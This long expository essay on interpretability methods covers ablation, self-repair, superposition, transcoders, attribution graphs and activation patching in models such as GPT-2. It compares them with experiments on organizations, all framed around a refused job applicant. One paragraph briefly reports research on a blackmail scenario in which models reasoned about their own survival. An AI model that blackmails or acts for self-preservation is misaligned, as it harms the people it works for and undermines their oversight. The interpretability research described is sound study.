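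Nobody has established why self-repair happens. A network never loses a head in normal use, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce the ability to compensate for one. McGrath and colleagues guess that training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that each layer corrects whatever error remains in the answer represented in the residual stream, so a later head would do any job that an earlier one had left undone. In support, they found that GPT-2's backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, they mention as counterevidence that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to get repaired. They also warn that some self-repair may just result from ablation putting a network into a state that never occurred in training.

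### The name circuit measured again

In 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues returned to GPT-2's name circuit and put a number on how much each head's effect depends on the rest of the network. The interaction effect is the difference between what damaging a head costs in the original run (NIE, from noising) and what restoring it gains in the altered run (PIE, from denoising):

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE}.$$

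In the earlier example with two heads and a score of 3 or 0, INT is −3 when either head is enough and +3 when the score needs both. INT would be zero for every head if the later layers only added up what they received. Its size depends on how much the change of input alters the head's output, how much it alters everything that bypasses the head, and how far the later layers depart from addition when they combine the two.

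| Head | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9, name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6, name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0, name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 5.5, induction head | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

For head 9.9, the interaction cancels almost all of what the head can add by itself. Damaging head 9.6 alone improves the model's performance, and the head ranks 142nd of 144 by the noising measure, even though it is one of the three that copy the answer.

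These are averages over 1,000 pairs of sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the average effect. Such an average would be a poor guide to what a head did for one applicant.

The same measurements led to a different account of the backup heads. If a head is a backup for the name movers, noising it should have a larger effect once they are ablated. The table gives the noising effect of several heads with the name movers intact and with all three ablated.

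| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.10, backup that behaves like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1, the same | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0, the same | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6, the same | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2, backup that attends to both names equally | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2, backup that favours the wrong name | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7, negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

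Three of the four backups that look most like name movers barely respond when the name movers are removed. Head 10.2 does respond, and fits the idea of a backup much better. The largest change, about 1.5, comes from head 10.7, which nobody had labelled a backup. It works against the right name in the intact model and stops doing so when the name movers are gone. This change is larger than the combined change in all eight backup heads. Much of the repair in the best-known example of backup heads therefore seems to come from a head that stops interfering.

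The comparison with 2022 isn't exact because Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages, whereas the new study used activations from paired sentences. Wang and colleagues also selected heads by their direct effect after the knockout, so a head could qualify by having the same modest effect before and after it. Mueller had classed backup heads as preemption, which fits head 10.2 but not a head that contributes the same amount with or without the knockout.

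Vaidvanathan and colleagues also removed whole groups of heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so the model did better with no working heads than with only the 118 outside the circuit. Those 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

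### Sentences that come back

A model can also repair its written reasoning. Suppose the model writes in its chain of thought that the applicant's last job was more senior than the one she is applying for. The engineers delete that sentence and let the model continue, and three sentences later it writes that she may be overqualified. If she is refused as often as before, the deletion hasn't shown that the point was unimportant, because the model has put it back in the text.

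Macar and colleagues measure self-repair in a model's chain of thought. They delete a sentence, resample the rest of the chain and look for the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they repeat this until no close match appears. They call the number of rounds in which the idea returns its resilience. They then estimate the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

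In the blackmail scenario, the sentences about survival had little effect on the outcome. They were also the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds, while sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove. Without the correction for ideas that return after removal, all categories of sentence looked about equally important.

Macar and colleagues don't take this as proof that self-preservation plays no role, since a motive could affect the model internally without appearing in the text. The correction works well for what is in the text, but it has no equally simple counterpart inside the network. A reader can recognize a returning idea because it means the same thing in English, but when two heads and forty neurons restore the lost score, the engineers have to find out which heads and neurons they are.

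### Working around the repair

One remedy is to keep later components from compensating for the removed head. The engineers ablate the head, hold everything after it at its original values, including the normalization factor, and measure how far the score falls.

If all later components stay fixed, removing a head changes the output only by the head's direct effect, which researchers can calculate from the activations of the intact run without an ablation. This avoids putting the network into an unnatural state, and it would have detected the 1.0 that the head in the opening example added. But it misses whatever a head does through other heads. In the Chinchilla experiments, early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, yet ablating them did great damage. The direct effect can also overstate a head's influence, because it includes everything the head writes even when a later neuron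 cancels 70% of it.

Path patching is a compromise that lets chosen components react and freezes the others. Rushing and Nanda recommend it, along with freezing the normalization and avoiding zero ablation. To use path patching, the engineers must know the circuit well enough to decide which reactions belong to the head's effect and which count as repair.

Mueller's experiments suggest another approach, which is to measure the effect somewhere other than the final answer. He illustrates the difficulty with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but the boulder didn't save him, since he would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, a part of a network can affect a later part that affects the output, yet have no effect on the output itself.

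A study of how a 70-million-parameter model continues numbered lists found an internal signal for "next item", but not what produced it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on the strength of that signal instead of on the model's answer. This revealed earlier signals, first for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Engineers who suspect that self-repair is masking a head's effect on the refusal could likewise measure its effect on the next step in the computation. The drawback is a longer list of parts, many of which may have had no influence on the decision.

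The remaining option is to remove the suspected backups as well. In another GPT-2 task, the model has to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the model's second neuron block reduced the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the third reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so when either block was ablated alone, the other had compensated for part of the loss.

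Heads that work in a chain give the opposite result. Removing one of the heads that suppress the repeated name lowers performance by 1.21, and removing the induction head that feeds it lowers performance by 1.08. Removing both lowers it by only about 1.79, less than the sum of the two, because removing the second head in a chain does less harm when the first is already gone. Joint removal therefore lets the engineers tell overlap from dependence, which they could not do by removing either head alone.

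Testing combinations of parts is difficult because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At a hundred runs a second, testing every triple for one applicant would take about 80 minutes, which is practical for a disputed decision. A model with 1,024 heads has 178 million triples, and the same test would take almost three weeks. Testing neurons would take even longer, because GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them, which make about 679 million pairs. Backups may also involve groups larger than three, and the number of possible groups of 144 heads is $2^{144}$, about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

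Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that exact methods are impractical for the models people now care about. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because they already knew what the three name movers did and could remove them together. An engineer with no idea what the heads do wouldn't know which group to try. Removing larger groups also takes the network further from any state that an application could produce, and the strange result for all 144 heads suggests that the resulting state may have little to do with the original decision.

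### Which part was responsible

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produced it in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal. In a clear case of preemption, the first answer seems right. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, and a head that contributed nothing to her refusal isn't part of the reason, even if it would have contributed had another head been removed.

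Engineers can also test this. McGrath and colleagues point to the theory of "actual causality" that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed with Pearl. It lets an investigator hold some variables at their original values while changing others. In the preemption row of the first table, the engineers hold B at its original value of 0 and remove A. The logit difference falls from 2.0 to 0, so A was a cause. When they remove only B, nothing changes. To run the same test on the committee, an investigator would have to remove the first member's veto while stopping the chair from objecting, but can only ask the chair what he would have done.

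The theory isn't settled. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* describes an example in which the theory seems to draw the line between preemption and overdetermination in the wrong place. Holding a hundred heads at their old values while changing another can also create a combination of values that no input would produce. These difficulties make the question harder, but it still has meaning. With overdetermination, the answer is that both heads contributed and either would have been enough, although someone may have hoped for a single cause.

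It is harder to establish how much a part contributed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the total effect of changing the input splits into three parts: one that runs through the head alone, one that bypasses it, and INT, which exists only because both change together. Head 9.9's noising effect includes INT and its denoising effect excludes it, and no further experiment on the network could show that either is the head's real share. Premise 4 therefore has to be weaker than it first looked. An ablation shows what difference a part made given everything else the network was doing and could do in its place, and the engineers have to report that background along with the number.

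## Parts that do several jobs

One member of the hiring committee controls the department's budget, knows more than the others about the technical side of the job, and is an old friend of the chair. Suppose an investigator could rerun the meeting without her, and this time the applicant got an interview. The investigator would know that she made the difference, but not whether she had worried about the salary, doubted the applicant's skills, or influenced the chair through their friendship, because removing her removes all three roles. The investigator can ask her about each one, but can't remove the friendship and leave her expertise in place.

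The second objection to Premise 4 is that networks have parts like her. Self-repair can hide what a part did, but here the engineers see a clear effect and don't know which of the part's jobs produced it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the input. If the engineers ablate a neuron that responds to employment gaps, French place names and misspelled words, and the "no" turns into a "yes", any of the three features could be responsible. Unlike the investigator, the engineers can find out how the network stores each feature and then change only one.

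### Three features in two neurons

Olah compares features to the variables in a computer program. A reader can learn very little from a line such as $y = x + 5$ without knowing what $x$ and $y$ stand for. Networks would be much easier to read if every neuron held one feature, as some neurons in image classifiers do, but this seems to be rare in language models. A likely reason is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

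"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When the features were usually present, a network with two neurons and five features kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each present only 5% of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Storing them this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference is seldom a problem.

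For three equally important and equally rare features in two neurons, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Let the features be a gap in the CV, short experience and spelling mistakes, with the directions

$$W_1 = (1, 0), \qquad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If an application shows only short experience, the two neurons have activations $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. Short experience gives $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 = 1$. The other two features each give $-\tfrac12$, which becomes 0. The network therefore recovers the right feature perfectly, although it has only two neurons for three features.

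Now the engineers set the second neuron to zero.

| Only feature present | Its readout before | Its readout after | Other readouts after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | Both 0 |
| Short experience | 1 | 1/4 | Spelling mistakes 1/4 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1 | 1/4 | Short experience 1/4 |

The second neuron matters as much for spelling mistakes as for short experience, but an engineer who ran this test only on applications with short experience would see the readout fall by three quarters and might label the neuron "experience". Without this neuron, the network also can't tell the two features apart, so an applicant with short experience now looks a little like someone who can't spell. The first neuron also affects several features. Setting it to zero erases the gap completely and lowers the other two readouts to 3/4.

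Interference shows up even without an ablation. If an application has both a gap and short experience, the activations add up to $\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$, and the network reads each feature at half its strength. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of the space a feature gets to itself as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle, this comes to $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14)$, or two thirds of a dimension each. They expect real networks to be less tidy, because real features differ in importance and often occur together.

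### Intervening on features

If neurons are the wrong unit, the engineers could erase a feature's direction instead, but this can interfere with other features even when the erased feature is absent. Suppose an application has only the gap, and the engineers erase everything along the direction for short experience. The gap's activations $(1, 0)$ have a component of $-\tfrac12$ along that direction, and removing it lowers the readout of the gap from 1 to 3/4. To avoid this, the engineers first have to work out which features are present, and then subtract only those.

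A sparse autoencoder does that job. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training penalizes both the error and feature activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one input. A stronger penalty on activity gives shorter descriptions that are easier to read, but usually a larger error. To remove the "short experience" feature, the engineers set its $f_i$ to zero, which changes nothing if it was already zero.

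A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how one feature leads to another. A transcoder goes further by predicting a whole neuron block's output from its input, using many more units than the block has but only a few at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

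In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of all later neuron blocks as well as their own. With it, they built a "replacement model" of an 18-layer language model and drew what they call attribution graphs. For the applicant's refusal, the engineers would proceed roughly as follows:

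1. Run the model on her application and record which features are active.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the neuron blocks, and hold every head's attention pattern at its original values. The direct effects between active features are then linear, so they simply add up.
3. Add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the altered model gives exactly the original output on this application.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each word in the application, each active feature and each error on every later feature and on the answer.
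5. Change the most important features in the original model and check that the answer moves as the graph predicts.

The graph might show that the dates on her CV activate a feature for employment gaps, which activates a feature for unreliability, which raises the score for "no". This is much closer to a reason than a list of attention heads is. But as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, attribution graphs describe why a model behaves as it does on a specific example. They regard interference between features in the weights as a central obstacle to extending that explanation to the model in general, and they studied the graphs mainly to avoid this obstacle. The limitation matters less to the applicant than to most people, since she is asking about one decision.

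### What the graphs leave out

The replacement model is a rough copy. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original model's top token on only 50% of prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes a correction that preserves the original outputs by adding back exactly what the transcoder missed. This hides the mismatch without explaining it, because the missing part appears in the graph as "error nodes" that have no interpretation. Suppose the margin of 2.0 in favour of "no" consists of 0.9 from the gap, 0.5 from short experience and 0.6 from error nodes. Then 30% of the margin is unexplained, and that part could include a factor the company would want to know about, such as the applicant's sex.

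Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also leaves out why a head attended to the dates, though it can show that information about them reached the end of the text. In a long application, which parts the heads attend to could account for most of the decision.

A more serious criticism is that the graph can be wrong even when the copy is good. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the method on a toy model whose real computation the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote chains of several steps as sums of single steps. In the applicant's case, the feature for the gap could write "no" directly into a late layer, and the step through unreliability would disappear from the graph although the model had taken it. The penalty on activity encourages this, because an account with one active feature is penalized less than an account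 with two. The applicant could answer a charge of unreliability with a reference from her last employer, but the graph would show her only that she had a gap. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Two problems that affect whole components also affect features. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say their analysis of interaction effects also applies to the features of sparse autoencoders. Zhang and Wang note that the step that decides whether a feature is active adds another source of error to gradient-based estimates, but they did not measure its size.

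Researchers still take the graphs seriously. Teams from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind collaborated on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia published. A free software package, *circuit-tracer*, lets anyone with a suitable open model draw a graph and test it by setting features to chosen values. The criticism from 2026 is a reason to run that test every time. A graph is a good source of hypotheses about the refusal, but the evidence for them comes from intervening in the original model.

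### A route the network never uses

Researchers who want to change one property can also search for its direction without a dictionary. In distributed alignment search, an optimizer adjusts a direction until copying the activation along it from one run to another changes the answer in the intended way. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed for the wrong reason.

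Their toy network copies its input to its output through three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0.

With input 1, the units are $(1, 0, 1)$, and with input 5, they are $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching the first run from the second along a direction that mixes the first two units equally gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for input 5, even though the patch did not change the third unit. The patch used variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. An earlier example similarly showed an intervention working through a unit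 that no natural input activates.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, aiming to make the model choose the wrong one. They chose the neuron block in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, although Wang and colleagues had not found that it contributed much. The first column of results gives the average share of the logit difference that a patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

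| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole neuron block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

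Patching the entire block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it cut the margin by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence anything later. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. The learned direction in the residual stream passed the same test, and further experiments on the heads that read it supported its role.

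Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to the toy network's third unit, which everybody agrees determines the output. Part of that direction, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, has no effect on the output, because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Without this part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that these directions simply reflect how networks spread information over many units, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them.

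They also doubt that the search found any structure in GPT-2's neuron block, because the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, while the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time by their figure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components pass on the position of the names, so a patch to one of them that reliably removed half the margin would matter even if it flipped no answers by itself.

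Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't settle the matter alone. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles of the toy network's units depend on how one describes the hidden layer, although they argue that in a real model such a redescription would have to mix activations from different components. But Wu and colleagues' reply doesn't show that the neuron block helped GPT-2 choose the name. For Premise 4, which concerns what a part did in the original decision, the −8% from the whole block is more informative than the 46.7% from one direction in it.

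### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, when the change is small enough for the network to respond almost linearly, the effects of separate (orthogonal) parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole:

$$e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}} \approx e_{\text{whole}}.$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer the other way. If one direction raises the applicant's score by 3 and everything else at that point lowers it by 2, patching the whole state raises it by 1. An engineer who reports 3 as the effect of "the gap direction" leaves out the opposing change of −2 that accompanied it in the original run.

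The sum, applied loosely to GPT-2's neuron block, suggests that the rest of the block contributed about −55%. Makelov and colleagues had considered this interpretation of their result, in which two opposing directions normally cancel, but they thought it implausible that so many neuron blocks would represent a feature twice only to cancel it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz mostly blame the search. Its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it selects directions whose effects are opposed by other parts of the state, which the patch leaves out. On a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, patching the learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, its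 effect came close to that target across fourteen models. Inside the network, directions found with the usual objective had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most of the places they tested, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

By this standard, even the successful case in GPT-2 looks somewhat inflated, since patching the learned direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the margin, while patching the whole stream removed only 123.6%. The direction may still carry the position of the names, but the extra 17 points aren't evidence that it does. Patching the whole state requires no training, so engineers who learn a direction for employment gaps have little excuse for skipping this check.

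### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found feature directions in a different way and tested them on much larger models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary and each layer, they calculated the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these calculations over a thousand ordinary prompts, so they didn't fit the directions to the answers they later wanted to change. They call this method the Jacobian lens and use the term J-space for the states that can be built from a small number of these directions.

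One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the direction for "spider" is strongly active in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the activation lies along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. If $V$ holds the two directions, $c$ the two amounts and $\sigma(c)$ the same amounts in reverse order, the new activation is

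$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku and 70% on both Sonnet and Opus.

The "spider" direction might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without affecting the reasoning. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at various depths. Swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

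They then measured how much of a concept their directions capture. For 90 prompts, they built a second representation of each concept without the lens by averaging the model's activations over other prompts that imply the same concept. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What they swapped | Expected new answer |
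| --- | --- |
| The lens's own token directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row uses the same precaution as the earlier work on self-repair. If later layers are left free, they could rebuild the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space, which seems to have produced most of the 28%.

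Another experiment comes close to separating the committee member's roles. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The direction for "Spanish" was active in both tasks, but only the first depended on it. The results were similar across eight passages.

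The method also fails quite often. In a test of sixteen questions, such as a country's capital, language or continent, the same kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. A failed swap is hard to interpret, because either the model may not use the concept or the lens may have missed the direction the model uses. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which would exclude "employment gap", though the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. The J-space also never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results come from a company's experiments on its own models.

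Suppose the engineers apply the lens to the applicant's refusal and find "unreliable" active at the end of her CV. If swapping it for "reliable" turned the "no" into a "yes", that would be good evidence that the model refused her partly because it had classed her as unreliable. Nobody could get comparable evidence from the committee. But the experiment may not work on a decision like hers. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, the model lost most of its ability to answer questions with an unspoken middle step, but it remained almost as good at simple classification, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. A one-word "no" to a job application could be either kind of task. If it is simple classification, "unreliable" could be active without affecting the answer, and the engineers would have to look for the reason in the much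 larger part of the activations that has no words attached.

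## Experiments that organizations do allow

Researchers have experimented on organizations for decades. They have sent employers applications from fictitious people, given free consultants to randomly chosen factories, and compared firms that suddenly lost a worker with firms that didn't. Premise 5, that organizations allow no comparable experiments, can therefore be true only if "comparable" sets a high standard. An engineer who patches an attention head changes one internal part, leaves the equations for all the others unchanged, and learns about one particular refusal. Researchers who study organizations usually achieve only part of this.

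### Fictitious applicants

The applicant may suspect that the committee turned her down because of her name. Researchers test employers for this kind of bias by sending them invented applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 such applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each job. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They also varied sex, age and some other details at random, and recorded whether the employer got in touch within 30 days.

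Employers contacted 24% of the applicants. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and the most biased fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike on average, but they can differ at any single job. Suppose a recruiter ignores names and contacts each of the eight applicants independently with a probability of 24%. She will still contact more white-named than Black-named applicants about a third of the time. The researchers therefore could learn little about one recruiter from eight applications, and had to pool many jobs to learn about a company. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method expected to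 be wrong for about one of them. Recruiters discriminated in filling at least 20% of the jobs at those companies, but the data don't show which jobs.

The results also allow some conclusions about individual cases. The reported figures imply that employers contacted about 23% of Black-named applicants and 25% of white-named ones. Of every 100 Black-named applicants, 77 heard nothing, and between 2 and 25 of those 77 would have heard back under a white name. For one of the 77 chosen at random, the chance that the name made the difference is therefore between about 3% and 33%, so the name probably wasn't decisive. The chance could be higher for someone who applied to one of the 23 companies. Kline and colleagues say it is unclear whether such statistics could win a discrimination case on their own, but they could help regulators decide which companies to investigate.

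In the résumé experiment on Qwen3-8B, the researchers could collect 500 answers for every combination of résumé and name, but an employer who received 500 copies of one résumé would notice. The engineers could also look inside the model, whereas an audit only shows what goes into a company and what comes out. Kline and colleagues did find that bias was much smaller at companies that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that the way a company organizes its hiring affects bias. But they didn't assign the phone numbers, so this is a correlation, like the engineers' finding that one activation is high in most refusals.

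### Changing how a company works

Researchers have also changed practices inside companies. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues offered free consulting to large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants. They stayed another four months at 14 of them, which belonged to randomly chosen firms, and introduced up to 38 practices, such as recording quality defects and tracking stock. The other six plants got only the diagnosis. Adopting the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year.

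The trial is closer to an ablation than an audit is, because the researchers intervened on the organizations themselves. But they changed many things at once, and 20 plants are far too few to work out which changes mattered. The 38 practices form 703 pairs, so the trial also couldn't test for interactions between practices.

The 17% is also an average, and nobody observed the effect on any one plant. If a plant's defects had been steady for months and fell as soon as the staff began to record them, the recording probably helped there. That conclusion assumes what Holland calls temporal stability, which is less plausible for a factory than for a light switch because orders, staff and cotton prices change all the time.

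Plants also go on changing after the experiment, whereas a network's weights stay as the engineer left them. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, went back nine years later and found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Many practices had also spread to other plants in the same firms.

The applicant's company could run a trial like this on its hiring by hiding employment dates from a random half of its committees. It would learn how much the dates lower the interview rate for people with gaps. The applicant would get a range of probabilities at best, and only if the company had started the trial before she asked.

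### When a member is suddenly missing

The closest equivalent to ablating a member of an organization is that person's disappearance. Resignations and firings are poor evidence, because whatever caused them may also have affected the firm. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used unexpected deaths instead. In German social security records, they found about 34,000 full-time workers under 65 who had died while employed at firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. None had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. The researchers matched each one with a living worker of the same age, sex and education level, with similar earnings, at a firm of the same size where nobody had died that year. Before the deaths, pay and employment had followed the same trends in both groups of firms.

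Firms compensate for a loss, much as networks do in self-repair. About 13% of the matched living workers had left their firms by the first July after the death, so a death removed 0.87 of a worker from a firm on average. Total employment was down by only 0.34 of a worker, so the firms had already made up about 60% of the loss. They did this mostly by hiring, taking on 0.40 of a worker more than the matched firms in the first year, 0.23 more in the second and 0.08 more in the third. The new hires were also older and more experienced than the people these firms would otherwise have hired, and so more like the worker who died.

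Full-time coworkers also earned an average of €187 more in the first year, a rise of about 0.7%. Over five years, all the coworkers at a firm together earned an extra €4,241, or about 13% of the dead worker's annual salary. Jäger and colleagues conclude that outsiders are imperfect substitutes, so firms pay more to keep the people they have. Coworkers were also 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay, whereas more of them should have left if they had wanted higher pay because the workplace had become less pleasant.

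Coworkers in the same broad occupation as the worker who died gained €224 in the first year, and those in other occupations gained about a third less. When a manager died, coworkers' pay fell, especially in other occupations, though the estimates are imprecise because there were fewer such deaths. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger and Heining (2022) also reported that pay in other occupations fell after the death of a high-skilled or specialized worker. This is probably because people with the same skills can replace each other, while people with different skills depend on each other's work. Similarly, removing one of two attention heads that can back each other up makes the other more important, while removing a head early in a chain makes the later ones less useful.

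An engineer can measure an attention head's direct effect by holding the outputs of later components fixed, but nobody can stop a firm from hiring or its surviving employees from learning a dead colleague's job. The measured effect of a death therefore always includes the firm's response, which may vary from firm to firm.

The study also measured wages rather than decisions. The small rise shows that the firms valued their remaining workers more, but not what the dead worker would have said in a meeting or how a vote would have gone. The researchers had no suitable data even on revenue or productivity.

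Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) came somewhat closer to decisions in *Do CEOs Matter?*, a study of Danish companies whose chief executives were hospitalized. Profitability and investment fell while the chief executive was ill, and the hospitalization of other senior executives had no similar effect. Studying hospitalizations has an advantage over studying deaths because a sick chief executive usually comes back, so the result doesn't mix the loss of one leader with the arrival of another. But a company's annual profit depends on thousands of decisions and on its customers. Even its investment combines many separate choices, and the study can't show which of them the chief executive would have made differently.

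When a member of the hiring committee is ill, the other three decide without her. The company could compare many hearings she missed through illness with many she attended to estimate whether she makes the committee stricter. It still wouldn't know whether her presence changed the decision about the applicant.

### Eight worlds with the same start

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close to rerunning history in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

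The songs' rankings came to differ between the worlds. The songs that people liked best when they chose independently rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. When the website made the download counts more prominent, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

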